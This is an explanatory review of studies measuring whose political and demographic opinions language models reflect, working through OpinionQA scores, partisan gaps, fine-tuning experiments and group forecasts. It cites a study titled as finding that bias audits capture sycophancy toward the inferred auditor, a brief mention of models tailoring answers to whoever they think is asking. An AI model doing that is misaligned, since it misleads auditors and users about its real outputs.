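# Whose opinions do newer chat models reflect? Repeating the Pew survey comparisons on models released after 2023

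## What did the 2023 study measure, and what counts as repeating it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them many questions that have no correct answer, such as whether easy access to guns causes violence or whether a decline in religion is bad for society. Any answer to such a question is closer to some people's views than to others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure whose views those are. The researchers gave nine language models questions from a large American opinion survey and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of respondents. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback, especially OpenAI's newest, gave answers closest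 to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans.

All nine models are now several generations old. Whether the finding holds for their successors depends partly on what counts as repeating the study, and deciding that requires knowing how the measurement works.

### The survey and the models

The human answers in the comparison come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 United States adults whom the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, pays to take surveys. Pew recruits panelists by writing to a random sample of household addresses. It surveys people without internet access by phone or lends them a tablet, and it weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds. It tests the wording of questions in focus groups and trial interviews.

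Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 of the panel's surveys, which Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021 with roughly 2,500 to 10,200 respondents each. It contains about 1,500 multiple-choice questions (the paper gives 1,498, though its survey-by-survey counts add up to 1,506), with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. The groups come from twelve traits, including party, ideology, income, education, age, race and religion. The questions cover guns, race, privacy and economic inequality, but also whether organic vegetables are healthier and how far people trust their spouse with money. Because much of OpinionQA is not very political, an average over all of it will make any partisan difference look small.

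Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict text from the internet and other sources. They then train it further on example answers and on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, which produces a preference-tuned model. All of today's chat models are preference-tuned. Of the nine models in the 2023 study, four were base models, two from OpenAI and two from AI21 Labs, and five were tuned, though not all in the same way. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on demonstration answers written by people, whereas text-davinci-003 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings act as a reward. Of the nine, text-davinci-003 is the most similar to later chat models.

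### From option letters to a score

Each prompt consisted of a survey question, its options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), so the researchers could read the probability of each letter directly, without generating an answer. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question on how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. For text-davinci-003, the log probabilities of the four substantive options were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two. Exponentiating these values and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 55%, 45%, and almost zero for the other two. These percentages are the model's opinion distribution, which has the same form as the shares of Democrats, or of widows,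 who chose each option.

Next comes a measure of how far apart two such distributions are. Most survey options have an order, and the measure ought to respect it: if everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that settles on "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that settles on "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance for this reason. One can picture each distribution as piles of sand on numbered spots, one spot per option. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. With N options in order, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a model and a group is:

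representativeness = the average, over all questions, of 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1))

A score of 1 means identical distributions on every question, and 0 means that model and group sit at opposite ends every time.

In an invented example, a question has four ordered options, and a model always picks the first. Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the options, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To match the Democrats, 30% of the model's answers have to move one step, 15% two steps and 5% three steps, for a total of 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75. Dividing by 3, the most steps an answer can move, gives 0.25, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.75 for Democrats. For Republicans, the total is 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.00, and the score is 0.33. The partisan gap, the Democratic score minus the Republican one, is 0.42 on this question.

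A model can lose points for concentrating on one answer, even the group's favourite. In the example, the model chose the Democrats' most popular answer but scored only 0.75 because half of the Democrats chose something else. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would also score 0.75 for these Democrats, which may be part of why critics later asked whether random answering could explain the results. The two parties score only 0.58 against each other, so a model that matches one perfectly cannot match the other well.

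The way the study handles refusals matters more now than it did in 2023. The calculation leaves out the option "Refused" and rescales the probabilities of the other options, so a model that put 90% of its probability on refusing would be scored on the remaining 10%. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately and found that text-davinci-003 put about 2% of its probability on refusing, close to the 1.5% of human respondents who refused.

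### What the scores were

The table gives the 2023 scores. The overall column compares each model with the whole public on a 500-question subset that the team used to test different prompt wordings. The group columns use the full dataset.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21) | base | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
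| j1-jumbo (AI21) | base | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.791 | +0.009 | 0.828 | 0.797 |
| ada (OpenAI) | base | 0.826 | 0.804 | 0.805 | −0.001 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | base | 0.793 | 0.781 | 0.769 | +0.012 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | tuned | 0.804 | 0.795 | 0.776 | +0.019 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | tuned | 0.710 | 0.696 | 0.705 | −0.009 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | tuned | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.703 | +0.011 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
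| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | tuned | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.742 | +0.020 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | tuned | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.679 | +0.039 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

OpenAI's tuned models matched the public's opinions less closely than the base models did, even though the tuning was meant to bring models closer to what people want. To put the models' scores in context, Santurkar and colleagues also compared people's opinions with each other. All 60 groups of people were closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

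The base models were closest to moderates, to people with low incomes and little education, and to Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's tuned series as closest to people who are liberal, well educated, well paid and mostly not religious, but the group scores vary more than that description suggests. Among ideological groups, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored highest with liberals, and only those two scored higher with the top income bracket than with the bottom one. The small text-ada-001 was closest to conservatives, and text-davinci-001 to moderates. The well-known finding that tuned models reflect the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people is therefore based mainly on two OpenAI models.

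The partisan gaps are also small, and they change with the question format. When the team repeated the whole exercise with the answer options in random order, the gap rose from 0.039 to 0.047 for text-davinci-003 and from 0.011 to 0.034 for text-davinci-001, while AI21's tuned model went from +0.019 to −0.011. The larger tuned OpenAI models leaned the same way in both versions. For the other models, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is hard to distinguish from an effect of formatting.

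"Closest to liberals" is a relative description. The base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals, and the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721. Its scores fell with every other group too, and liberals were among the groups with the smallest drops. This happened because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, including an approval rating of over 99% for Joe Biden, and no group of people is so uniform. When the researchers replaced each group's answers with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 matched this sharpened version of liberals and moderates. They called the result something close to a caricature, which seems fair.

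Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 aligned with conservatives on religion, so the lean varied by topic. The models as a set poorly represented people over 65, the widowed, Mormons and frequent churchgoers, although for text-davinci-003 the difference by age had almost vanished (0.698 for people over 65, 0.700 for adults under 30). The groups closest to the tuned models resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with hardly anyone over 65. This resemblance suggests a cause but cannot establish one, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models or what data it used.

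### Default answers and steered answers

All these scores describe default answers, which a model gives when the prompt contains only the question. The 2023 study also measured steered answers, for which the prompt first names a group. To steer a model toward Democrats, for example, the researchers showed it a previous survey question with the answer "Democrat" filled in, gave it a short self-description by a Democrat, or told it to answer as if it were one. They tried 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, kept whichever of the three prompts worked best, which is a generous way to score.

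Steering raised most models' scores a little, by similar amounts for different groups, so the groups that a model represented badly without steering mostly still scored lower than the others. With steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans.

Default answers matter to someone who asks a chatbot about gun laws without hinting at their own politics, while steered answers matter to a researcher who wants to use a model as a stand-in for survey respondents. A model could be equally good at predicting Republicans' and Democrats' answers and still answer like a Democrat when nobody specifies a group. We can therefore infer very little about a model's default lean from good steering scores.

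Much of the later work that uses OpinionQA is about steering, and none of the four studies described here repeats the default measurement, even though their questions and formulas look similar. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes the dataset as a popular one for simulating people and for fitting models to diverse preferences, and uses a version with 500 contentious questions. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses nearly all of the 2023 method, including letter probabilities, Wasserstein distances and separate scores by demographic group, but applies it to prompts that assign the model a persona. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) departs further from the original. Its prompts name an ideology, a gender and a race, and ask the model to write down what percentage of such people would pick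 each point on a scale, which tests the model's knowledge of public opinion. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) trains models on artificial Democratic and Republican feedback made from OpinionQA's survey answers, rather than measuring existing models.

### Three ways to repeat the measurement

Among the studies that test default answers, the closest repeats keep both the questions and the metric. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, put 1,506 questions from the same 15 surveys to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read the probabilities of the option letters, and computed the same normalised distance. This was a side check in a study of fine-tuning, but the unmodified GPT-4.1 served as the baseline, so readers can compare its score with those of 2023. Such a repeat can confirm or overturn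 the 2023 figures for the overall score, the partisan gap and, in principle, any of the 60 groups. In practice it covers only the groups reported, which here include party and ideology but not education or income.

Doing more of this is difficult because many companies that host models no longer show customers the letter probabilities, so researchers have to let the model answer and record the letter it writes. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) did this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, with six models and 1,540 items from the same surveys. Their main run took one sampled letter per question and treated it as the model's whole distribution, as with the model in the four-option example that always picks option 1. The Wasserstein distance is then the average number of steps between the model's pick and a group member's answer.

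That change can lower the scores. Suppose a model puts 55% on option 1 and 45% on option 2, much like text-davinci-003 on the gun question. With full probabilities, it would score 0.90 for the invented Democrats and 0.48 for the invented Republicans. With one sampled letter, the same model's expected scores are 0.75 and 0.45, so the partisan gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.30. Averaged over many draws, a sampled letter can never score better than the full distribution it came from. The loss is small when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Törnberg and Schimmel drew repeated answers to the 500 most partisan items and usually got the same letter each time, so the loss is probably modest for their six models.

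A repeat with sampled letters can thus confirm a direction, such as that a model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most questions, and it can rank models that went through the same procedure. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 between two such studies would not show that models had become less representative. Törnberg and Schimmel mostly avoid this problem by reporting the share of questions on which a model is closer to one party. They also group respondents slightly differently, by which party they lean toward, whereas the 2023 study used the party label people chose for themselves.

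Other studies use different questions. Törnberg and Schimmel gave the same six models 25 items from Pew's Political Typology quiz, a short questionnaire that sorts people into political types. They coded each answer as liberal or conservative following Pew's own scoring and averaged the results on a scale from −1 to +1. A left-leaning score supports the claim that a model leans left on political questions, and it is useful because it does not depend on the mix of topics in OpinionQA. But the score does not compare the model with any group of people, so it cannot show that a model is closer to graduates than to people who left school early, or to the rich than to the poor. It also cannot detect the collapse onto a single answer that made text-davinci-003 a poor match even for the liberals it resembled most.

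## Are newer chat models still closer to Democrats than to Republicans?

Both studies that repeat the default measurement on newer chat models found them closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Only one study reports the average difference, which is small, about the same as in 2023, and depends heavily on which questions are included. Tests with other questions usually show a lean toward Democrats too, though on some of them it shrinks or disappears.

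### Six models, one letter per question

Törnberg and Schimmel ran their test in April 2026 on GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All six date from 2024 or 2025. In the baseline phase, the researchers used no system prompt (instructions a developer can put before a conversation) and gave no hint of who was asking. For each of the 1,540 Pew items, they checked whether the model's single-letter answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

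Every model was closer to Democrats on a majority of the questions, with shares from 57% to 63%. A model with no lean should be near 50%. If the questions were independent, 57% would be about five standard errors above that, given how many questions there are. Pew often asks several similar questions in a row, so they are not fully independent, and the true number of standard errors is smaller.

Luck looks even less likely on the questions that divide the parties. The six models were closer to Democrats on 75–82% of the 293 items where Democrats and Republicans differed by more than 0.2, and on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan items. By subtraction, the share must be roughly between 51% and 60% on the 1,247 items outside the group of 293, where the parties answer more alike, so some models may hardly lean at all on those questions.

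The models' answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but they don't match Democrats' answers exactly. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' representativeness scores for Democrats ranged from 0.69 for Gemini to 0.83 for GPT-5. Single-letter answers account for part of the difference between the models and Democrats.

Törnberg and Schimmel could not extract a usable letter from 6.8% of the answers in this phase, and they left those answers out. This could matter if the failures were mostly refusals on touchy subjects. But a model that was closer to Democrats 57% of the time, with the average failure rate, would still be closer to them 53% of the time even if every missing answer would have been closer to Republicans. The paper gives only one failure rate for all six models, so the result is less secure for any model that failed much more often than the others.

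The same phase included two political quizzes. On the 25 items from Pew's Political Typology quiz, the models scored between −0.18 and −0.70, where −1 means that every answer was liberal. If each answer counts as either liberal or conservative, a score of −0.70 means about 85% liberal answers and −0.18 about 59%. With only 25 items, 59% is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance, so the quiz is weak evidence about the model that scored −0.18.

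The other quiz was the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42 and the other five models scored between −1.10 and −1.23. A habit of agreeing cannot explain these scores, because agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of the statements and as left-wing on only 20, so a respondent who agreed with everything would score right of centre.

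### GPT-4.1 and the size of the gap

Graham and colleagues report average scores for the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Its representativeness was 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, a partisan gap of +0.047. It scored 0.717 for liberals, 0.660 for conservatives, and 0.688 for the public as a whole.

A gap of less than 0.05, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, seems hard to square with models that are closer to Democrats on 60% of questions and on four-fifths of the divisive ones. The two results are compatible because Democrats and Republicans answer many of the Pew questions in much the same way, and a model cannot be much nearer to one of two groups that stand close together. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so on any question:

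distance(model, Republicans) − distance(model, Democrats) ≤ distance(Democrats, Republicans)

The left side of the inequality is the model's partisan gap on that question. If the parties are 0.05 apart, the gap cannot exceed 0.05, however partisan the model's answer is.

A hypothetical survey of 100 questions shows how this affects an average. The parties are 0.25 apart on 20 divisive questions and 0.05 apart on the other 80. A model is closer to Democrats on 16 of the divisive questions and 44 of the others, and closer to Republicans on the rest, with the largest possible gap each time. It is closer to Democrats on 60% of all questions and 80% of the divisive ones, much like the six models above, but its average gap is only ((16 − 4) × 0.25 + (44 − 36) × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.034. A model that was closer to Democrats on all 100 questions would have an average gap of at most 0.09.

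So +0.047 does not mean "4.7% biased", and comparing it with a maximum of 1 is a mistake. The share of questions has the opposite weakness, since it counts a tiny difference the same as a large one.

Other scores can make a lean look even smaller. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) sorts models' answers on polarised topics into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral, and subtracts the Republican share from the Democratic one. It then multiplies the difference by a factor that falls toward zero as the answers spread more evenly. If 60% of a model's answers are pro-Democrat and 20% fall in each of the other two categories, the plain difference is 0.40 but the weighted score is about 0.05. A reader who sees only the weighted score could easily mistake this model for a neutral one.

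### Fine-tuned versions as a yardstick

Fine-tuning experiments give a better sense of how large +0.047 is. Graham and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of politically slanted questions and answers, then asked each copy the Pew questions. The economics answers were in dry academic prose. The music answers were about favourite songs and artists, in the voice of either a progressive fan of pop and indie or a conservative fan of country.

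| Version of GPT-4.1 | Extra training | Democrats | Republicans | Whole public | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.688 | +0.047 |
| Econ-Left | 200 left-leaning economics answers | 0.701 | 0.628 | 0.669 | +0.072 |
| Econ-Balanced | 200 balanced economics answers | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.708 | +0.034 |
| Econ-Right | 200 right-leaning economics answers | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.708 | +0.008 |
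| Music-Left | 100 answers from a progressive music fan | 0.696 | 0.620 | 0.663 | +0.076 |
| Music-Right | 100 answers from a conservative music fan | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.644 | −0.058 |

Training on two hundred right-leaning answers about economics removed most of the gap, and training on the same content in a chattier tone eliminated it (−0.002). Left-leaning training widened it by about 0.025. By this measure, the unmodified GPT-4.1 is closer to the deliberately left-leaning versions than to the right-leaning ones. But the measure is rough. Even training on balanced economics answers moved the gap by 0.013, so a difference of that size between two models need not reflect any political intention.

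The separate party scores show that Econ-Right became much closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats, which also made it more representative of the whole public. Econ-Left and Music-Left moved away from Republicans without getting any closer to Democrats. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 already gives the typical Democratic answer, or one to the left of it, on many questions, so pushing it further left overshoots.

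For comparison, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on artificial feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 partisan OpinionQA questions not used in training, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be random variation between training runs, since the team did not train pairs on the same feedback to check. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained mostly on Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3–4% of questions.

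### Which topics produce the gap

Graham and colleagues break the gap down by survey topic only for the fine-tuned versions, so it is unknown which topics account for the unmodified model's +0.047. For Econ-Left, the gap was +0.21 in the survey the paper labels "Guns (2020)", +0.14 on both economic inequality and sexual harassment, and +0.10 on family and relationships. It was +0.09 both on climate and in a 2017 survey about guns. On race in America, automation, misinformation and trust in science, it was between 0.00 and +0.01.

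Econ-Right ranged from −0.03 on family and relationships to +0.06 on sexual harassment, so its overall gap of nearly zero averages out some leaning in both directions. The widest contrast was between the two music versions in the "Guns (2020)" survey, with gaps of +0.23 and −0.23. By the triangle inequality, the parties must be at least 0.23 apart on average in that survey, which allows a much larger gap than most of the dataset does.

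A gap near zero on a topic may occur because the parties agree or because the model's answers are about equally far from both. The published figures do not separate these cases, and this limitation matters for a subject like race, on which the parties tend to disagree.

### Why there is no trend to read off

The gap is 0.047 for GPT-4.1 and 0.039 for text-davinci-003, but this doesn't show that it grew, because shuffling the answer options moved text-davinci-003's gap by the same 0.008. GPT-4.1 also scores slightly lower for Democrats, at 0.709 against 0.718. This doesn't show that it reflects less Democratic views, because Graham and colleagues do not report how far it concentrated its answers on single options.

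Törnberg and Schimmel's shares of questions cannot be compared with the 2023 averages. The two reruns suggest that the direction of the lean has not changed and that GPT-4.1's lean is roughly similar in size to its predecessor's. They cannot show whether the lean has grown or shrunk by a few hundredths.

### Do other questions give the same answer?

The largest comparison outside the Pew surveys uses more recent voters and models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, later extended to models from 2026) tested 43 models on 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey with about 60,000 respondents in each of the two years used, 2022 and 2024. The paper reduced the 2022 answers to one dimension with principal components analysis, which finds the line along which respondents differ most. On this scale, the average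 strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

All 41 models placed on this scale fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

The prompt told the model to pretend to be a US voter, so these are not quite default answers. But it named no party, and Aldahoul and colleagues also ran the questions without that instruction. Among 33 models that took a position on at least half of the questions under every wording, agreement between the two versions averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For a model whose answers split evenly between support and opposition, a kappa of 0.7 means the same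 answer on 85% of questions. The role changes some answers, but it does not seem to create the lean.

Here too, the lean varies by issue. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. The models leaned furthest left on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most positions fell between those of the two parties' strong supporters. The lean could also reverse within a single model. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

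When Aldahoul and colleagues told the models to vote as members of the House on 1,221 bills and resolutions from Congress, instead of answering survey questions, much of the pattern disappeared. The models' positions covered most of the range between the parties, and they matched the majority vote of each party about equally often. GLM 5 Turbo, one of the most Democratic models on the voter survey, was among the most conservative on the bills. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill rarely makes its political direction obvious. That seems right, and it would mean that opinion surveys partly measure how models respond to recognisably partisan wording.

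*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on social media posts by politicians from several countries. Most of the models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. But in this dataset the Republicans were the governing party and the Democrats the opposition, and most of the models also preferred Russia's opposition to its ruling party. The American result alone therefore can't show whether the models favour Democrats or whichever party is out of power.

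The clearest case of a disappearing lean comes from Switzerland. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models on the questionnaire of the voting-advice site Smartvote and on 48 real referendums. On the referendums, most models agreed most with the centrist and centre-right parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, rather than with the Social Democrats and the Greens. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of the votes. Grok did so in only 60.4%, because it voted No on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Swiss parties do not correspond closely to American ones, so this result does not contradict the Pew reruns. But it shows that a model can look progressive on statements of principle and centrist on concrete proposals such as referendums, which OpinionQA does not include.

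*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used OpinionQA itself and found a different pattern, but it tested seven open reward models, which score candidate answers while a developer trains a chatbot. Each model scored every option on 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle turned the scores into opinion distributions and ranked demographic groups by how closely their opinions matched these distributions. People who gave their party as "Other" ranked consistently high, and people with more extreme ideologies ranked low. The result is weak evidence about the default answers of today's assistants, because users don't chat with reward models and several of the models tested date from 2023.

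## Are they still closer to educated and higher-income Americans?

The two reruns of the default measurement don't show whether newer models are still closer to educated and higher-income Americans, because neither team published scores by education or income. Törnberg and Schimmel compared their six models with Democrats and Republicans, and Graham and colleagues reported GPT-4.1's scores by party and ideology. Other recent studies give results by education, income, age, religion and race, but they mostly asked models to predict how people would answer, and a model can predict a group's answers well without giving the same answers itself.

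The evidence on income was already thin in 2023. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored higher with the top income bracket than with the bottom one, by 0.006 and 0.016.

Researchers still repeat the claim, often citing studies of old models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites only Santurkar and colleagues for differences by education, religion and socioeconomic status. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* states that models default to the views of people with more education and higher status, citing a 2022 paper. Readers of a 2026 paper could easily mistake the claim for a finding about current chatbots.

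### Forecasts of what the public would answer

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) scores five newer models against about 50 American groups, using OpinionQA questions and the 2023 distance measure. The prompt named no group, as in the default measurement, but it asked what percentage of people would choose each option, and the team treated those percentages as the model's opinion distribution. The scores therefore show how well a forecast of the whole public fits each group, so they don't repeat the default measurement.

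| Model | College graduates | No high-school diploma | Education gap | $100,000 or more | Under $30,000 | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.921 | 0.888 | +0.033 | 0.907 | 0.939 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.876 | 0.844 | +0.032 | 0.857 | 0.884 | −0.027 |
| Mistral Large | 0.857 | 0.827 | +0.030 | 0.841 | 0.861 | −0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.886 | 0.870 | +0.016 | 0.869 | 0.902 | −0.033 |
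| OLMo 2 7B | 0.650 | 0.692 | −0.042 | 0.640 | 0.657 | −0.017 |

Four of the five models made forecasts that fit college graduates better than people without a high-school diploma. The exception was OLMo 2 7B, a small model that gave no usable percentages for about a quarter of the questions. All five models' forecasts fit the lowest income bracket better than the highest, which is the reverse of the 2023 finding.

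The forecasts also fit adults under 30 better than people over 65, although the difference was only 0.002 for Llama and 0.004 for Claude. White respondents scored lowest of the five racial groups with every model. Among religious groups, atheists had the lowest average score across the five models (0.805), just below agnostics and Mormons (both 0.813). Muslims had the highest (0.868).

Atheists and Mormons probably both score so low because their answers differ from the national average, though in different ways, and a forecast of the whole public best fits groups whose answers are close to that average. The low score for atheists therefore doesn't contradict the 2023 finding that OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who are mostly not religious. A model could give the typical atheist's answers when asked for its own and still correctly forecast that most Americans would answer differently.

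The samples are also very small. Kambhatla and colleagues used 38 OpinionQA questions and calculated the scores on a held-out tenth of them, about four questions. They describe the sample for each group as low, at four to six examples. With four questions, Claude's entire education gap could come from one question on which the two groups' scores differ by 0.13.

The direction of the education gap also changed with the survey. On the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health, all five models' forecasts fit people with higher education better than people with only primary schooling. On the World Values Survey, which covers moral and social values in 66 countries, all five fit people with primary schooling better than people with doctorates. These surveys cover other populations and have small test sets, so they are not evidence about Americans, but they are a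 good reason not to conclude from a handful of questions that models generally fit graduates better.

### Predictions for named groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, measured steered answers by naming a group in the prompt, such as people without a high-school diploma, and reading the probabilities of the option letters. They then trained the models on 3,229 other Pew questions to see whether the predictions improved. They mainly used base models because tuned ones tend to do worse at this task. Before the extra training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had an average distance of 0.308 from the named groups, compared with 0.178 for spreading the probability evenly over the options.

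Before this training, Mistral 7B's distance was 0.136 for college graduates and 0.134 for people without a high-school diploma. It was 0.147 for the top income bracket and 0.127 for the bottom one. A lower distance means a closer match, so the model predicted poorer people's answers somewhat better than richer people's, and predicted the two education groups about equally well. Two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, with differences of at most 0.007 by education and 0.014 by income.

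All three models date from 2023. Suh and colleagues also give figures for Llama 3 70B, which came out later. But 14 pairs of its group figures are repeated, in the same order, as its figures for 14 surveys. One set is presumably a copying mistake, so the group figures are unreliable.

Suh and colleagues' study is more useful for showing how sampling error affects comparisons by education. They repeatedly resampled the people in each group and measured how far the new answers were from the original ones. The average distance was 0.018 for college graduates but 0.043 for people without a high-school diploma, who made up only about 5% of respondents in one of the surveys. Random error in a group's answers tends to make any model look further from that group. This affects the least educated most in every such comparison, and could account for some of Claude's education gap in the table above.

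Naming a group in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use the information. Before Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further, its predictions for different education levels did not follow the differences between the real groups. Afterward they did, even for four education levels left out of the training data. In the five models that Kambhatla and colleagues tested, group labels did not improve forecasts on average, with scores of 0.835 without a label and 0.834 with one.

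*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger income gaps, but for people in China. The researchers gave each model a survey respondent's personal profile and checked whether it predicted that person's answer. One question asked whether a rich person deserves better medical services. GPT-4o predicted the answers of 12% of low-income respondents and 50% of high-income ones, and DeepSeek-V3 predicted 14% and 50%. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o also did worse for people without a college degree (16%) than for people with one (33%).

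Qwen 2.5's accuracy for low-income respondents was far higher, at 55%, but only because it gave the same answer for 99.89% of the low-income profiles and more than half of those respondents had chosen that answer. Among American respondents, Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on a question about abortion differed more by party and ideology than by any other trait.

### Predicting a group's answers and sharing them

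Kambhatla and colleagues also asked the models to pick an answer themselves, five times per question and again without naming a group, so a model's forecasts can be compared directly with its own answers. Averaged over all groups, Claude 3.5 scored 0.917 for its forecasts and 0.725 for its own answers, and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.884 and 0.670. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the five answers are often the same while a forecast is spread across several options. But the models' ranking also changed. Claude had the best forecasts of the five models, while Llama and Mistral scored highest for their own answers, at 0.753 each.

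These answers come from newer chat models and are close to the default answers that the 2023 study measured. Scores by education and income would be a small, direct test of the old finding, but Kambhatla and colleagues published group breakdowns only for the forecasts.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested what produces group differences when a model answers on people's behalf. They gave eleven open models a 15-item demographic profile and eight earlier answers from each survey respondent, then asked the models to predict the respondent's answers to other questions. In one version they shuffled the profiles, so a graduate's earlier answers might come with the profile of someone who never finished high school. They then compared the predictions by respondents' real traits and by the traits in the shuffled profiles. More group differences appeared when they grouped by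 the shuffled profiles, so the models relied more on the profile than on the person's earlier answers.

Even with the correct profiles, the models made groups look more alike than they are. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin. A steered score by education or religion therefore depends heavily on what a model associates with the label in its prompt, and default answers come from prompts without such a label.

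### How party, education and income overlap

Default scores by education would still need careful interpretation. College graduates and people without a religion vote Democratic more often than other Americans, so a model that leans Democratic will tend to look closer to both groups, even if neither education nor religion has a separate effect.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a model that always picks a single option. Its distance from a group is then the average of its distances from the group's members. If opinions depended only on party, and everyone were either a Democrat or a Republican, the result would be:

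education gap = (Democratic share of graduates − Democratic share of non-graduates) × partisan gap

Suppose 60% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates are Democrats. A partisan gap of 0.047, like GPT-4.1's, would then produce an education gap of 0.15 × 0.047, or about 0.007, even if education had no separate effect. Shuffling the answer options changed text-davinci-003's partisan gap by about as much. A slightly higher score for graduates would therefore be weak evidence of anything beyond the partisan lean.

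The same calculation suggests that party does not fully explain the 2023 result on income. The calculation applies fairly well to text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option for most questions. If the model's partisan gap of 0.039 were the only source of its income gap of 0.016, the Democratic share would have to be about 41 percentage points higher in the top income bracket than in the bottom one, which is implausible. Something else probably contributed, such as differences of opinion between richer and poorer members of the same party, or differences in how evenly each group's answers are spread over the options.

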